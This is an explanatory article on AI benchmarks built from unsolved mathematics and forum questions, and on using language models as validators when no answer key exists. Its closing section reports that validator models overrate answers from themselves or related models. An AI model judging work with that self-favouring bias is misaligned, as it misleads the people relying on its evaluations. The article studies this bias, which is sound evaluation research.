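# Benchmarks of unsolved questions and validating AI answers without known ground truth

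## What it means to test a model on a question nobody has answered

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. For most language model benchmarks, the organisers write questions and an answer key, which they keep from the model. A program then scores the model by the share of its answers that match the key. This method requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer that somebody knows independently of the model. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks without ground truth, using open problems in mathematics or questions that have gone unanswered for years on public forums. These groups have to judge the models' answers by other means.

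### The exam and its troubles

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a typical exam. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model receives a problem, reasons and runs Python code within a limit of a million tokens (word fragments), and submits a short function that returns the answer, often an integer. A correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, regardless of the reasoning. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, put the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics at under 1%, because the answers are large numbers or complicated objects.

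Scores on exams of this sort soon no longer distinguish the leading models, because they all come to score near the top. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, two of which are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on this set, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable scored about 90% and OpenAI's newest models a little higher, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* by Yang-Hui He (2026), one of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the tier.

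The usual response is to write harder questions. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *UQ* that the harder an exam writer tries to make a question, the less it resembles anything people actually ask. Benchmarks that collect real requests from users have the opposite weakness, since common requests tend to be easy. They argue that unsolved questions avoid both problems, because people have tried and failed to answer them, and somebody wanted the answers before any model came along.

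Answer keys can also be wrong, and FrontierMath's was wrong far more often than its makers first thought. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and when Besiroglu and colleagues ordered second reviews of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42%. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty, and Epoch AI repaired 123 and removed 5. Of the 50 in Tier 4, 19 were faulty, and it repaired 12 and removed 7, which left 338 problems across all tiers.

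Some of these faults make models lose credit for correct answers. The January 2026 changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a Tier 4 problem with a defective grader. When Epoch AI regraded the old submissions, it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. Several models had also correctly answered a public sample problem that Epoch AI had misstated. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems had denied credit for correct answers, a perfect model could have scored at most 62%. Part of the rise from 38% to 90% may therefore come from better questions.

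### Hidden, private and unknown answers

A question is unsolved if no correct answer to it is publicly known when the model is asked. Someone may still know the answer privately, so it is easy to confuse three quite different situations.

In FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4, the answers exist and the organisers hide them. A public Tier 4 sample by the number theorist Ken Ono, which He reprints, starts from two infinite expressions, F and G, in a complex variable z. The solver must find the smallest prime ℓ₁ that meets four conditions, one of which is that the equation Y² = X³ − ℓ₁²X has no rational solutions beyond the three obvious ones with Y = 0. This prime determines another, ℓ₂. The solver then works out the limit of F − G + F/G − G/F as z approaches ℓ₁/(4ℓ₂) from above, finds the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has this limit as a root, and combines the polynomial's values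 at ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ into an integer of about seventy digits. The integer seems to be there only for marking. He explains that with an exact number, nobody has to check a proof.

Keeping an answer key private also requires trusting whoever holds it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had held back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the number of problems is small.

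In First Proof, only the person who wrote each question had the answer. Eleven mathematicians started the project in February 2026 by publishing ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question's author had a proof of roughly five pages or less and had never put it online. The group posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February.

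Question 6 concerns graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. If we give every vertex a number, we can add up, over all edges, the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends. A set S of vertices is ε-light if the edges inside S contribute at most a fraction ε of this total, whatever numbers we pick. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph with |V| vertices, for every ε between 0 and 1, contains an ε-light set of at least cε|V| vertices. In a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of vertices, a set of two or more vertices is ε-light exactly when it contains at most a fraction ε of all the vertices. So the question is whether every other graph has an ε-light set about that large, up to a constant factor.

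The author already had a proof, so the question was certainly solvable. But a program could not grade replies by comparing them with that proof, because another correct proof may look nothing like it. An expert has to read each reply.

The remaining benchmarks use questions that nobody has answered. UQ, from Stanford and other universities, takes 500 of them from the Stack Exchange forums. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an Epoch AI project separate from Tiers 1–4, uses research problems where a program can check a proposed solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and requires a formal proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

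One of the 68 is the Erdős–Straus conjecture, that for every whole number n greater than 2, 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some distinct positive whole numbers x, y and z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Anyone can check a single case by hand, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that such a sum always exists or found an n without one.

An unsolved question works as this kind of test only until somebody solves it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pilot of open problems included a request for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular finite group, the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians had tried and failed to find one, but by the autumn of 2026, according to He, one existed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI retires solved problems because later models could look up the solutions, and that it publishes no percentage score per model for the same reason.

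### Why announced discoveries do not replace a benchmark

By the summer of 2026, AI systems had answered some open questions without any benchmark, so one could reasonably ask why a test is still needed. Adamczewski and Bloom list the best-known cases. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more problems.

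Terence Tao (2026) objects that most such evidence did not come from controlled conditions. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he criticizes the evidence for reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help, and contamination by earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat these criticisms and add that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

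Reporting bias means, in Tao's words, that "successes are announced and failures are not". The Erdős benchmark shows how much this can hide. In the controlled run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, which raised the total to 5, including a problem Erdős first posed in 1931. A company could have truthfully announced those five without mentioning the other 63 conjectures, or the 172 completed attempts on 56 of them that all failed. It could also have left out the cost, which was over $220,000 for all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the controlled run.

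Human help is harder to see from outside. An expert who chooses the approach, spots the dead ends and rewrites the prompt may be doing much of the work. The first batch of First Proof had this problem because its organisers let anyone try the questions in any way they liked. According to an account from the Harvard Mathematics Department, it was hard to tell in some cases how much of the work had been done by the AI and how much by the mathematicians coaxing it. For the follow-up, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes as a more formal benchmark, the organisers tested only four systems and ran the tests themselves.

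Contamination is the one fault on Tao's list that controlled conditions cannot fix. If the literature already contains a solution, or most of one, a model may have seen it in training. The choice of question can reduce this risk. Abouzaid and colleagues kept a question only if their trial runs with AI systems had not turned up an earlier answer that they had missed. An open problem reduces the risk further because it has no complete solution for a model to reproduce. Still, solving one does not always take new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had overlooked, and that experts may need time to tell whether this has happened.

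An announcement usually concerns one system, so it doesn't show whether a rival or last year's version would have managed the same. Adamczewski and Bloom gave all 68 conjectures to five models on equal terms, and the four models other than GPT-6 Astra resolved none.

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, used random sampling to supply the missing denominator, the number of problems attempted. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 at random and gave them to OpenAI's GPT models in up to three passes. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. No experts checked them, so 125 out of 200 is a count of claimed solutions. On a benchmark with known answers, the answer key would show which claims were correct.

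### Judging questions and answers without a key

Nie and colleagues identify two difficulties in testing a model without an answer key. Somebody has to decide whether the question is a good one and whether an answer to it is right.

A flawed question can look sound. Some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected were objects such as the trivial group, which has a single element, or a graph with one vertex. These seem to refute the conjecture as written, but quite possibly not as intended. Statement fidelity is the match between the written and intended versions. A question may also have no answer of the kind it asks for. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable as posed, for instance because the object they request does not exist. An exam writer who has to produce an answer will notice some of these defects, although the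 FrontierMath corrections suggest how many still get through.

Answers then have to pass a screen. This may be a validator (a language model, or several in sequence, judging without an answer key), a verifier program written for one problem, a proof checker such as Lean's, a panel of referees, or an online community. Any screen can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

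Suppose models submit 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right. The base rate, the share of right answers before any screening, is 10%. A screen accepts 80 of the 100 right answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so it produces 20 false negatives and 90 false positives. Its recall, the share of right answers that it accepts, is 80%. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is only 47% (80 out of 170), even though it classifies 89% of all answers correctly.

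Now give the same screen harder questions, with only 10 right answers in the 1,000. It accepts 8 of those and, at the same rate as before, 99 of the 990 wrong ones. Precision drops to 8 out of 107, about 7%. In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of wrong answers that the screen accepts,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is small, the term with f dominates, so even a modest rate of false positives lets through more wrong answers than right ones. For questions that nobody has answered, b is unknown and probably small. Researchers can estimate r and f on questions with known answers, but they must assume that the screen makes mistakes at the same rate on unanswered questions.

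## How unsolved questions are found and filtered

The base rate of right answers depends heavily on which questions the organisers choose. Questions already answered in an old journal raise it, because a model can look up or remember the answer, while questions with no possible answer lower it. The organisers have no answer key to identify such questions, so they rely on indirect signs: a question's age, the attention it has had, a language model's assessment, or the judgement of mathematicians.

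### UQ's three filters

Nie and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users vote on posts. They used simple rules to cut these to 33,916. A question had to be at least two years old and have no answers at all, rather than just no accepted answer. It also had to rank in the top 10% of its site's unanswered questions by votes and meet minimums that varied by site, from 200 to 2,000 views and from 5 to 75 net upvotes. The rules excluded questions with more than 5,000 views per vote, which were often vague, as well as questions with images, "why" in the title, or a "homework" or "advice" tag.

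Two OpenAI models did the next round. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question. Then o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it replies, read the question with GPT-4o's answer and judged five things:

- the chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct, which had to be 40% or less;
- the chance that experts in the field could solve the question, which had to be 70% or less;
- whether the question was clearly stated;
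- whether it was solvable in principle;
- whether somebody could mark an answer right or wrong objectively.

o4-mini made each judgement three times. Nie and colleagues averaged the percentages and required three yeses on each of the other criteria. 7,685 questions survived.

Human review then cut these to 500. Reviewers saw each question's votes and views, along with three more attempted answers, from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the answers were clearly wrong, the question was probably hard. On the busiest sites, however, Nie and colleagues mostly took the questions with the most votes, reasoning that forum users had already vetted them. Their counts for each site imply that about 414 of the 500 were chosen by popularity at this last step. They also gave extra human checks to a "diamond" subset of 25 questions with exceptional engagement (at least 2,000 views and 75 net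 upvotes on the Mathematics site).

The filters changed the mix of subjects a great deal, as the counts by Stack Exchange category show.

| Category | After the rules | After the models | Share the models kept | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (includes mathematics) | 21,344 | 6,167 | 29% | 395 |
| Technology | 8,994 | 152 | 2% | 52 |
| Life & Arts | 2,922 | 1,330 | 46% | 35 |
| Culture & Recreation | 394 | 27 | 7% | 16 |
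| Business | 245 | 8 | 3% | 2 |

The model stage removed almost all technology questions, probably because o4-mini rated them as answerable by GPT-4o or a competent engineer. In the final set, 349 of the 500 questions come from three sites: MathOverflow (a forum for research mathematicians), Mathematics, and Theoretical Computer Science. All 35 Life & Arts questions come from the Science Fiction & Fantasy site.

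### Models that choose the questions and attempt them

Nie and colleagues report that the model stage left a much harder set of questions. By o4-mini's estimates, the average chance that experts could solve a question fell from 77.8% to 32.2%, and the average chance that GPT-4o had answered it correctly fell from 51.2% to 14.1%.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because o4-mini produced both the scores used to filter the questions and the scores used to measure the filter's effect. Removing every question with a high score lowers the average even if the scores are meaningless. If o4-mini's percentages had been random numbers between 0 and 100, keeping only questions at 40 or below would still have cut the average from 50 to 20. The later test of eight models is better evidence that the questions are hard, because even the best model produced answers that passed the validator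 on only 15% of them.

When o4-mini marks GPT-4o's answers, it acts as a validator and can make both kinds of error. It may keep an easy question in the set by rejecting a right answer, or drop a hard question by accepting a wrong one. The second error matters because it removes questions that invite convincing wrong answers, which a benchmark of this kind should include. Nie and colleagues found elsewhere in their study that OpenAI's models overrate one another's answers, which suggests that o4-mini made this error fairly often.

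Choosing questions by one model's failures also biases later comparisons against that model. In the test, none of GPT-4o's answers passed the validator, partly because a question entered the pool only if o4-mini judged that GPT-4o had probably failed it. Models with similar training may share some of this disadvantage, but the effect is probably small for models much stronger than GPT-4o.

The wording of the filter prompt could have mattered too. Nie and colleagues told o4-mini that they wanted questions "even unsolvable by human experts" and then asked it how likely experts were to solve each one. That could have lowered the estimates, although their average of 77.8% before filtering suggests that any effect was small.

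### Selection by mathematicians

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, working mathematicians proposed the problems and an editorial board of three reviewed them. Epoch AI wanted problems that mathematicians care about and have seriously tried to solve. The board sorted them into four tiers of notability:

- **Moderately Interesting:** somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions, but no large research programme treats it as a priority.
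- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher would be happy if their typical work reached this standard, but few people outside the subfield would pay attention.
- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a field as broad as number theory would take notice and probably learn the outline of the solution.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about the result, which might be among the best of the year.

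The definitions of the tiers above the lowest concern how many people would care about a solution and don't directly measure how hard it would be to find. When a problem seemed to fit more than one tier, the board chose the lower one, because downgrading a problem after a model had solved it would be disappointing.

The three board members have different tastes, as they say in the commentary that Epoch AI publishes with the problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester expects every mathematician to wonder why some of the problems were included. He thinks the most one can hope for is that each problem is reasonably difficult and interests at least some mathematicians. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto writes that he does "not care for" some of them, though he defers to specialists. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, finds all of them interesting.

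Romik calls a problem's open status a "strong, honest signal" of difficulty. Bloom is more cautious, noting that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem and then found a short, elegant proof. His caution probably comes partly from running a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. Adamczewski and Bloom recall that Bloom used to criticise people for treating the site as a benchmark, because its problems vary enormously in difficulty, importance and the effort anyone has put into them. Many of the problems that AI systems solved had been obscure until the site made them popular, and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

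FrontierMath Erdős is Bloom's attempt to do better. He chose 65 of the 652 open problems on the site, which became 68 conjectures because two of the problems have several parts. He included only problems whose proof or disproof, if found by a human, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no target number and no upper limit on difficulty. He also didn't select problems by the cash prizes Erdős attached to some of them. Many of the 68 carry large prizes, many carry none, and he left out some problems with large ones.

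He also tried to make the conjectures independent, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. This matters for scoring because a model should not get several points for one good idea. But seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a single insight might settle all seven, though this would surprise them. They describe the selection as "very personal and subjective" and biased towards Bloom's favourite topics.

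Votes on a forum combine many people's tastes, but most voters could not tell whether a question is deep or merely appealing. Bloom can tell in the fields he knows, and his list leans towards them. His method also needs people who have spent years with the problems, and there are hardly any such people for UQ's questions about history or old computers.

### Questions that somebody has already answered

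A question can stay unanswered for years because nobody able to answer it has seen it. Estimates from o4-mini suggest that this is common on forums. Before the model filters were applied, o4-mini put experts' average chance of solving an unanswered forum question at 77.8%.

Nie and colleagues solved one question themselves. A user wanted the title of a comic they had read in Norwegian around 1990, in which astronauts on Jupiter's moon Europa are thrown into a future ruled by a computer called Aries. It was a 1971 *Jeff Hawke* story, and a website described the plot. Questions like this mainly test searching, and Nie and colleagues accept that models built for browsing the web might quickly answer some of them.

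UQ's filters also don't check the comments under a question, where users often leave partial solutions. One question in the set is whether a collection of numbers keeps growing forever if you start with the fractions and repeatedly add the solutions of a certain type of equation. o3-pro answered that nobody knows, but that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, a well-known unproved statement, is true. The user who posted the question thought this was right but noted that much of it was already in the comments. Nie and colleagues counted the answer as correct, with the label "borderline".

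Published solutions to research problems in mathematics can be very hard to find. On Bloom's website, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched online for a published solution without success. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site had this label. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how two mathematicians gave GPT-5 every open problem and told it to look for a solution regardless of the label. It found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, but anyone can check the references. Since other people had already solved the ten problems, this is evidence that GPT-5 can search the literature, not that it can solve open problems.

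An ordinary search would miss some of these solutions. Problem #1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether this region always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that it does not, in a remark between two theorems that relied on an earlier paper of his in German. The published review of the 1961 paper did not mention this result. The solution to #515 was part of a more general theorem from 1984, in a paper that used different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem.

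Ten is a minimum, since GPT-5 may have missed others. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems in January 2026. One of these, #397, was not among the ten but turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another AI system formalised the January proofs in Lean, but a proof checker cannot test whether a proof is new.

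People who pose a question may not know that it has already been answered. Bubeck and colleagues relay an account from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that one of them had helped pose years earlier. After several false arguments, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of half the result, and the researchers worked out the other half. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full result almost three years before, with exactly the same proof of GPT-5's half. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, but a fresh instance of the model named his paper when they later asked about the question.

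This suggests an easy precaution: asking models to search for an existing solution before asking them to produce one. Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post failed searches on the Erdős site. Bubeck and colleagues call such a failure a "soft certificate" that the literature contains no solution. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the models miss existing solutions, and that rate can't be calculated from a list of successful searches.

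### Questions with no answer of the required form

In FrontierMath: Open Problems, a program can confirm that a submitted object has the required properties but usually cannot confirm that no such object exists. No model can pass if there is no such object or if the smallest one is too large for a computer to check.

Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of these problems are unsolvable, by combining very rough guesses about each one. It left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It kept those where opinion is divided, especially if they are important. One of them amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a central question about four-dimensional shapes. If the conjecture is true, the problem has no solution. A model that proved the conjecture would fail the checking program, but Epoch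 AI would credit the model once mathematicians had accepted the proof.

The range is so wide that nobody knows whether a perfect model would solve 60% of the problems or 90%. Litt concludes in Epoch AI's commentary that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". Failures are also harder to interpret, since a model may fail because it is weak or because there is nothing to find.

The Erdős benchmark mostly avoids this difficulty because a model can succeed by proving either a conjecture or its negation. Adamczewski and Bloom mention one exception, which is that a conjecture might be independent of the axioms Lean uses, so that neither it nor its negation can be proved from them.

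Bloom had to adapt problems that don't ask a yes-or-no question. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, so Bloom included three conjectures, one for each number. A proof of one would disprove the other two, which makes this the one deliberate exception to his rule that the conjectures should be independent.

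UQ relies on o4-mini to check whether a question is solvable in principle, and o4-mini had to rate a question as solvable three times for it to pass. The model can probably detect a question that contradicts itself. But even experts cannot tell whether an unproved statement has a proof, so a positive rating from o4-mini adds little information in such cases.

### Problems that turn out to be minor

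Solving an open problem may teach mathematicians very little. Liu gives the example of Erdős Problem #728, which was open when an AI system solved it but was minor and could be solved with known methods. Even the solution to a famous problem can be less important than it seems. Liu notes that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions settled a well-known statement, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

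Both FrontierMath projects try to prevent this by judging a problem's interest in advance, and both sets of organisers admit they may misjudge it. Litt warns in Epoch AI's commentary that solutions to some problems in its set may be more or less implicit in existing papers. He is particularly wary of problems that ask for a new record, such as a larger example of some object than anyone has found. A model might break the record with a new idea or just with more computing power, and mathematicians can only tell which by studying the solution. Bloom says he may have to revise his view of how hard some problems were.

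Bloom may have overestimated the difficulty of Erdős problem #74, which he had selected as one of the most difficult and interesting problems still open. In it, Erdős and two colleagues asked about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, meaning that their vertices can almost be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in all six of its attempts, at a cost of between $47 and $271, and that the argument is elementary. The result still matters because people in the field wanted to know whether the conjecture was true, and a short proof may be more useful to them than a long one. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have yet to digest the five solutions properly.

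Because people judge how interesting a problem is partly in hindsight, a count of solved problems can overstate or understate progress. Bloom urges readers of Epoch AI's scoreboard to ask whether the methods behind each solution are new and whether they help with other problems.

### Replacing solved questions

Questions drop out of these benchmarks when humans solve them, as well as when models do. Epoch AI lost one problem before launch, when a human solution appeared after the board had accepted the problem. Open problems have probably been solved faster since then. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and 20 August 2026. Among papers whose authors disclosed substantial help from AI, they found 717 records of named open problems. A language model labelled 510 of these fully resolved based on the authors' own descriptions,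 so that figure includes claims nobody has checked. Combinatorics and number theory had the most records. Epoch AI's set and Erdős's problems both lean towards these two fields, so these benchmarks may go out of date sooner than others.

Nie and colleagues suggest issuing a new, numbered version of UQ once experts have confirmed solutions to at least 20% of the questions. They could draw replacements from the more than 7,000 questions that passed the model filters. As of September 2025, experts had confirmed solutions to 10 of the 500 questions (2%), and Nie and colleagues had no new version planned. Version numbers make it clear which questions a score refers to, but scores on different versions cannot be compared directly.

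Epoch AI does not promise to replace the problems it retires. It marks a record-breaking problem as solved once a model beats the original record. It may then test models on beating the new record, but by default this no longer counts as part of the benchmark, because nobody has yet put comparable effort into the new target.

As models solve problems in such a set, unsolvable ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose that 5 to 20 of 50 problems have no solution. If models solve 25 of the others, the unsolvable share rises from 10–40% to 20–80%. A later model could then be much better than its predecessors and still solve fewer new problems than they did.

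To keep models comparable, Adamczewski and Bloom propose leaving out every conjecture resolved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This is fair in that no model can have read the proofs, but it also removes the successes of earlier models. Without the five conjectures it resolved, GPT-6 Astra scores zero, like the four weaker models, so the smaller set no longer distinguishes it from them.

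The smaller set also favours new models. It contains only conjectures that earlier models failed to resolve, and some of those failures were bad luck. GPT-6 Astra proved #548 and #571 in only one of three attempts each. If those attempts had failed too, both conjectures would still be in the set, and a new model that proved one of them would appear to have done something GPT-6 Astra could not. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to rerun the older model on the same conjectures, with the same number of attempts and the same budget as the new one.

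## Language models as judges of answers with no answer key

Nie and colleagues ran eight models on UQ's 500 questions and got 4,000 answers, far more than they could ask experts to read. They used validators built from language models to screen the answers first, so experts only had to read the ones that passed.

### Whether checking is easier than answering

This kind of screening assumes that a model can recognise a right answer to a question it could not answer itself. That is plausible for some questions, such as those asking for a proof, which may take years to find but can be rejected for one false step. For other questions, such as when a road was built, a model that doesn't know the answer has little to check a proposed answer against.

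To test the premise, Nie and colleagues needed questions with known answers, so they used Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very hard questions that experts in many subjects wrote to test AI models. They left out the multiple-choice questions, drew 500 of the rest at random and had several models answer them. Each model then judged the other models' answers without seeing the answer key. o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but about 65% of its verdicts were right. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering. Nie and colleagues call the difference between the two accuracies the generator-validator gap.

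The two percentages are hard to compare, however, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time and a guess at an open-ended question is almost never right. Most of the answers being judged were also wrong. If the other models did no better than o3, a validator that rejected every answer would have been right at least 80% of the time, so a score of 65% does not show that o3 could tell right answers from wrong ones. Precision and recall are better evidence of whether it could.

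Nie and colleagues also ran the same validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had known answers but otherwise met UQ's criteria. The results followed much the same pattern, which suggests that the validators work on more than exam questions. But the sample is small, and because someone had already answered each question, the test cannot show how validators behave on questions that no one has yet been able to answer.

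Models that are better at answering questions are usually better at judging answers too. One exception is o3, which answered fewer exam questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately.

### The parts of a validator

Nie and colleagues built their validators from three checks, each of which is a prompt to a language model:

- Cycle consistency: a model reads only the answer and infers what the question must have been. It then compares this with the real question to see whether the answer addresses it.
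- Fact and logic check: the model looks for false statements, miscalculations and faulty reasoning. The prompt asks it to be strict about errors but to lean towards accepting a claim when unsure.
- Correctness check: the model works out a full or partial solution of its own and compares the answer with it. The prompt tells it to reject any answer that is incomplete, contains an error or merely says that the problem is open.

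Cycle consistency can catch an off-topic answer, but a false proof of the right theorem will pass. The correctness check is much more demanding because the model largely has to solve the question again, which removes some of the advantage that checking is supposed to have over answering.

A single verdict may be a fluke, so the validators use several. In repeated sampling, the model judges the same answer several times from scratch. In iterated reflection, the model is given its earlier verdict and a prompt to reconsider. Reflection lets the model correct itself, but its verdicts are not independent, because each is influenced by the one before.

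The validator then combines the verdicts. Under a majority vote, an answer passes if more than half the verdicts are positive, and under a unanimous vote all of them must be. A pipeline applies the checks in order and stops at the first failure. UQ's default validator is a three-stage pipeline in which o3 runs the cycle consistency check, then the fact and logic check, then the correctness check. At each stage o3 gives a verdict and reconsiders it twice, so an answer needs nine positive verdicts to pass.

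### One answer in the pipeline

One of UQ's history questions asks when and where the first overland road from Sweden to Finland was built. The person who posted it wanted a purpose-built road, not a hunting track that had gradually widened. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the route ran around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia and crossed the Torne River near Tornio. It dated the road's origins to the 17th century and said an official route certainly existed by the 18th.

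The answer passed the first stage because it was plainly about the road in question, and it also passed the fact and logic check. At the correctness stage, o3 wrote that the route was the only plausible one, but that the answer narrowed the date only to about a century and cited no sources. It listed evidence that a good answer could have used, including a 1622 regulation on roadside inns. When prompted to reconsider, o3 twice repeated its verdict in fewer words without giving new reasons, and the answer failed.

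A human reviewer approved o3's reasoning. The pipeline had found the answer too vague to settle the question, but had not found anything false in it. o3 had no web access, so it relied on memory for the 1622 regulation, as Gemini presumably had for the founding of Tornio.

In one mathematical example, the pipeline found a definite error in a proof written by o3. The proof assumed that any bounded continuous function can be approximated uniformly by functions that are zero outside a compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded region). At the fact and logic stage, o3 rejected its own proof and gave as a counterexample the function that equals 1 everywhere on the line, which differs by 1 from any such approximation wherever the approximation is zero. This is the kind of case the premise is about, because spotting one false step was easier than writing a correct proof.

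### Measured error rates

Nie and colleagues compared validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 100 from each of five models. They checked each validator's verdicts against the exam's answer key. The recall figures imply that about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were right.

| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain request for a verdict | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
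| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three-stage pipeline | 73.2% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| o3, plain request for a verdict | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, one correctness check | 70.6% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline, one verdict per stage | 75.4% | 24.0% | 42.0% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline, three verdicts per stage | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline, five verdicts per stage | 81.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
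| Five models, correctness check, majority vote | 45.0% | 18.0% | 90.8% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three-stage pipeline, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

When simply asked for a verdict, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted about 445 of the 500 answers. Of those, 13.3% were right, almost the same share as among all 500, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The pipeline raised Claude's accuracy from 21.6% to 73.2%, mostly by rejecting far more answers. A validator that rejected everything would have scored 87%, higher than any validator in the table.

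Claude's 20% precision in the pipeline is also less impressive than it looks, because accepting answers at random would have given about 18%. The three figures in that row are consistent with each other only if about 18% of the answers were right, so Nie and colleagues may have used a different sample for it.

The o3 pipeline did better. Its figures are consistent with a set of 496 answers, from which it accepted 22 of the 64 right ones and 49 of the 432 wrong ones. On those counts, about 31% of the accepted answers were right, up from about 13% before screening, but the pipeline rejected nearly two-thirds of the right answers.

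Requiring both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept an answer gave the highest precision, 40%. Only 16 of 40 accepted answers were right, a sample small enough that the true figure could plausibly be between 26% and 55%. Adding more models does not help if they are weak judges. A majority vote of five models had a precision of 18%, lower than o3's 22% with the same correctness check.

Extra rounds of reflection stopped helping after a point. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of verdicts per stage from three to five, the o3 pipeline accepted six fewer right answers (16 instead of 22) but only four fewer wrong ones (45 instead of 49). These counts are small enough that chance may have contributed, but more checks also made results worse with repeated sampling. When o3 made five correctness checks instead of three, and an answer had to pass all of them, precision fell from 29% to 26% and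 recall from 25% to 14%. Asking the same model again removes random errors but probably not mistakes that the model makes every time.

### Bias towards related models

Nie and colleagues compared the share of each model's answers that a validator accepted with the share that were right. With simple prompts, Gemini favoured its own answers when used as a validator, Claude overrated every model's answers, and OpenAI's models overrated their own and one another's. The bias was smaller for o3 than for o3-mini but did not disappear.

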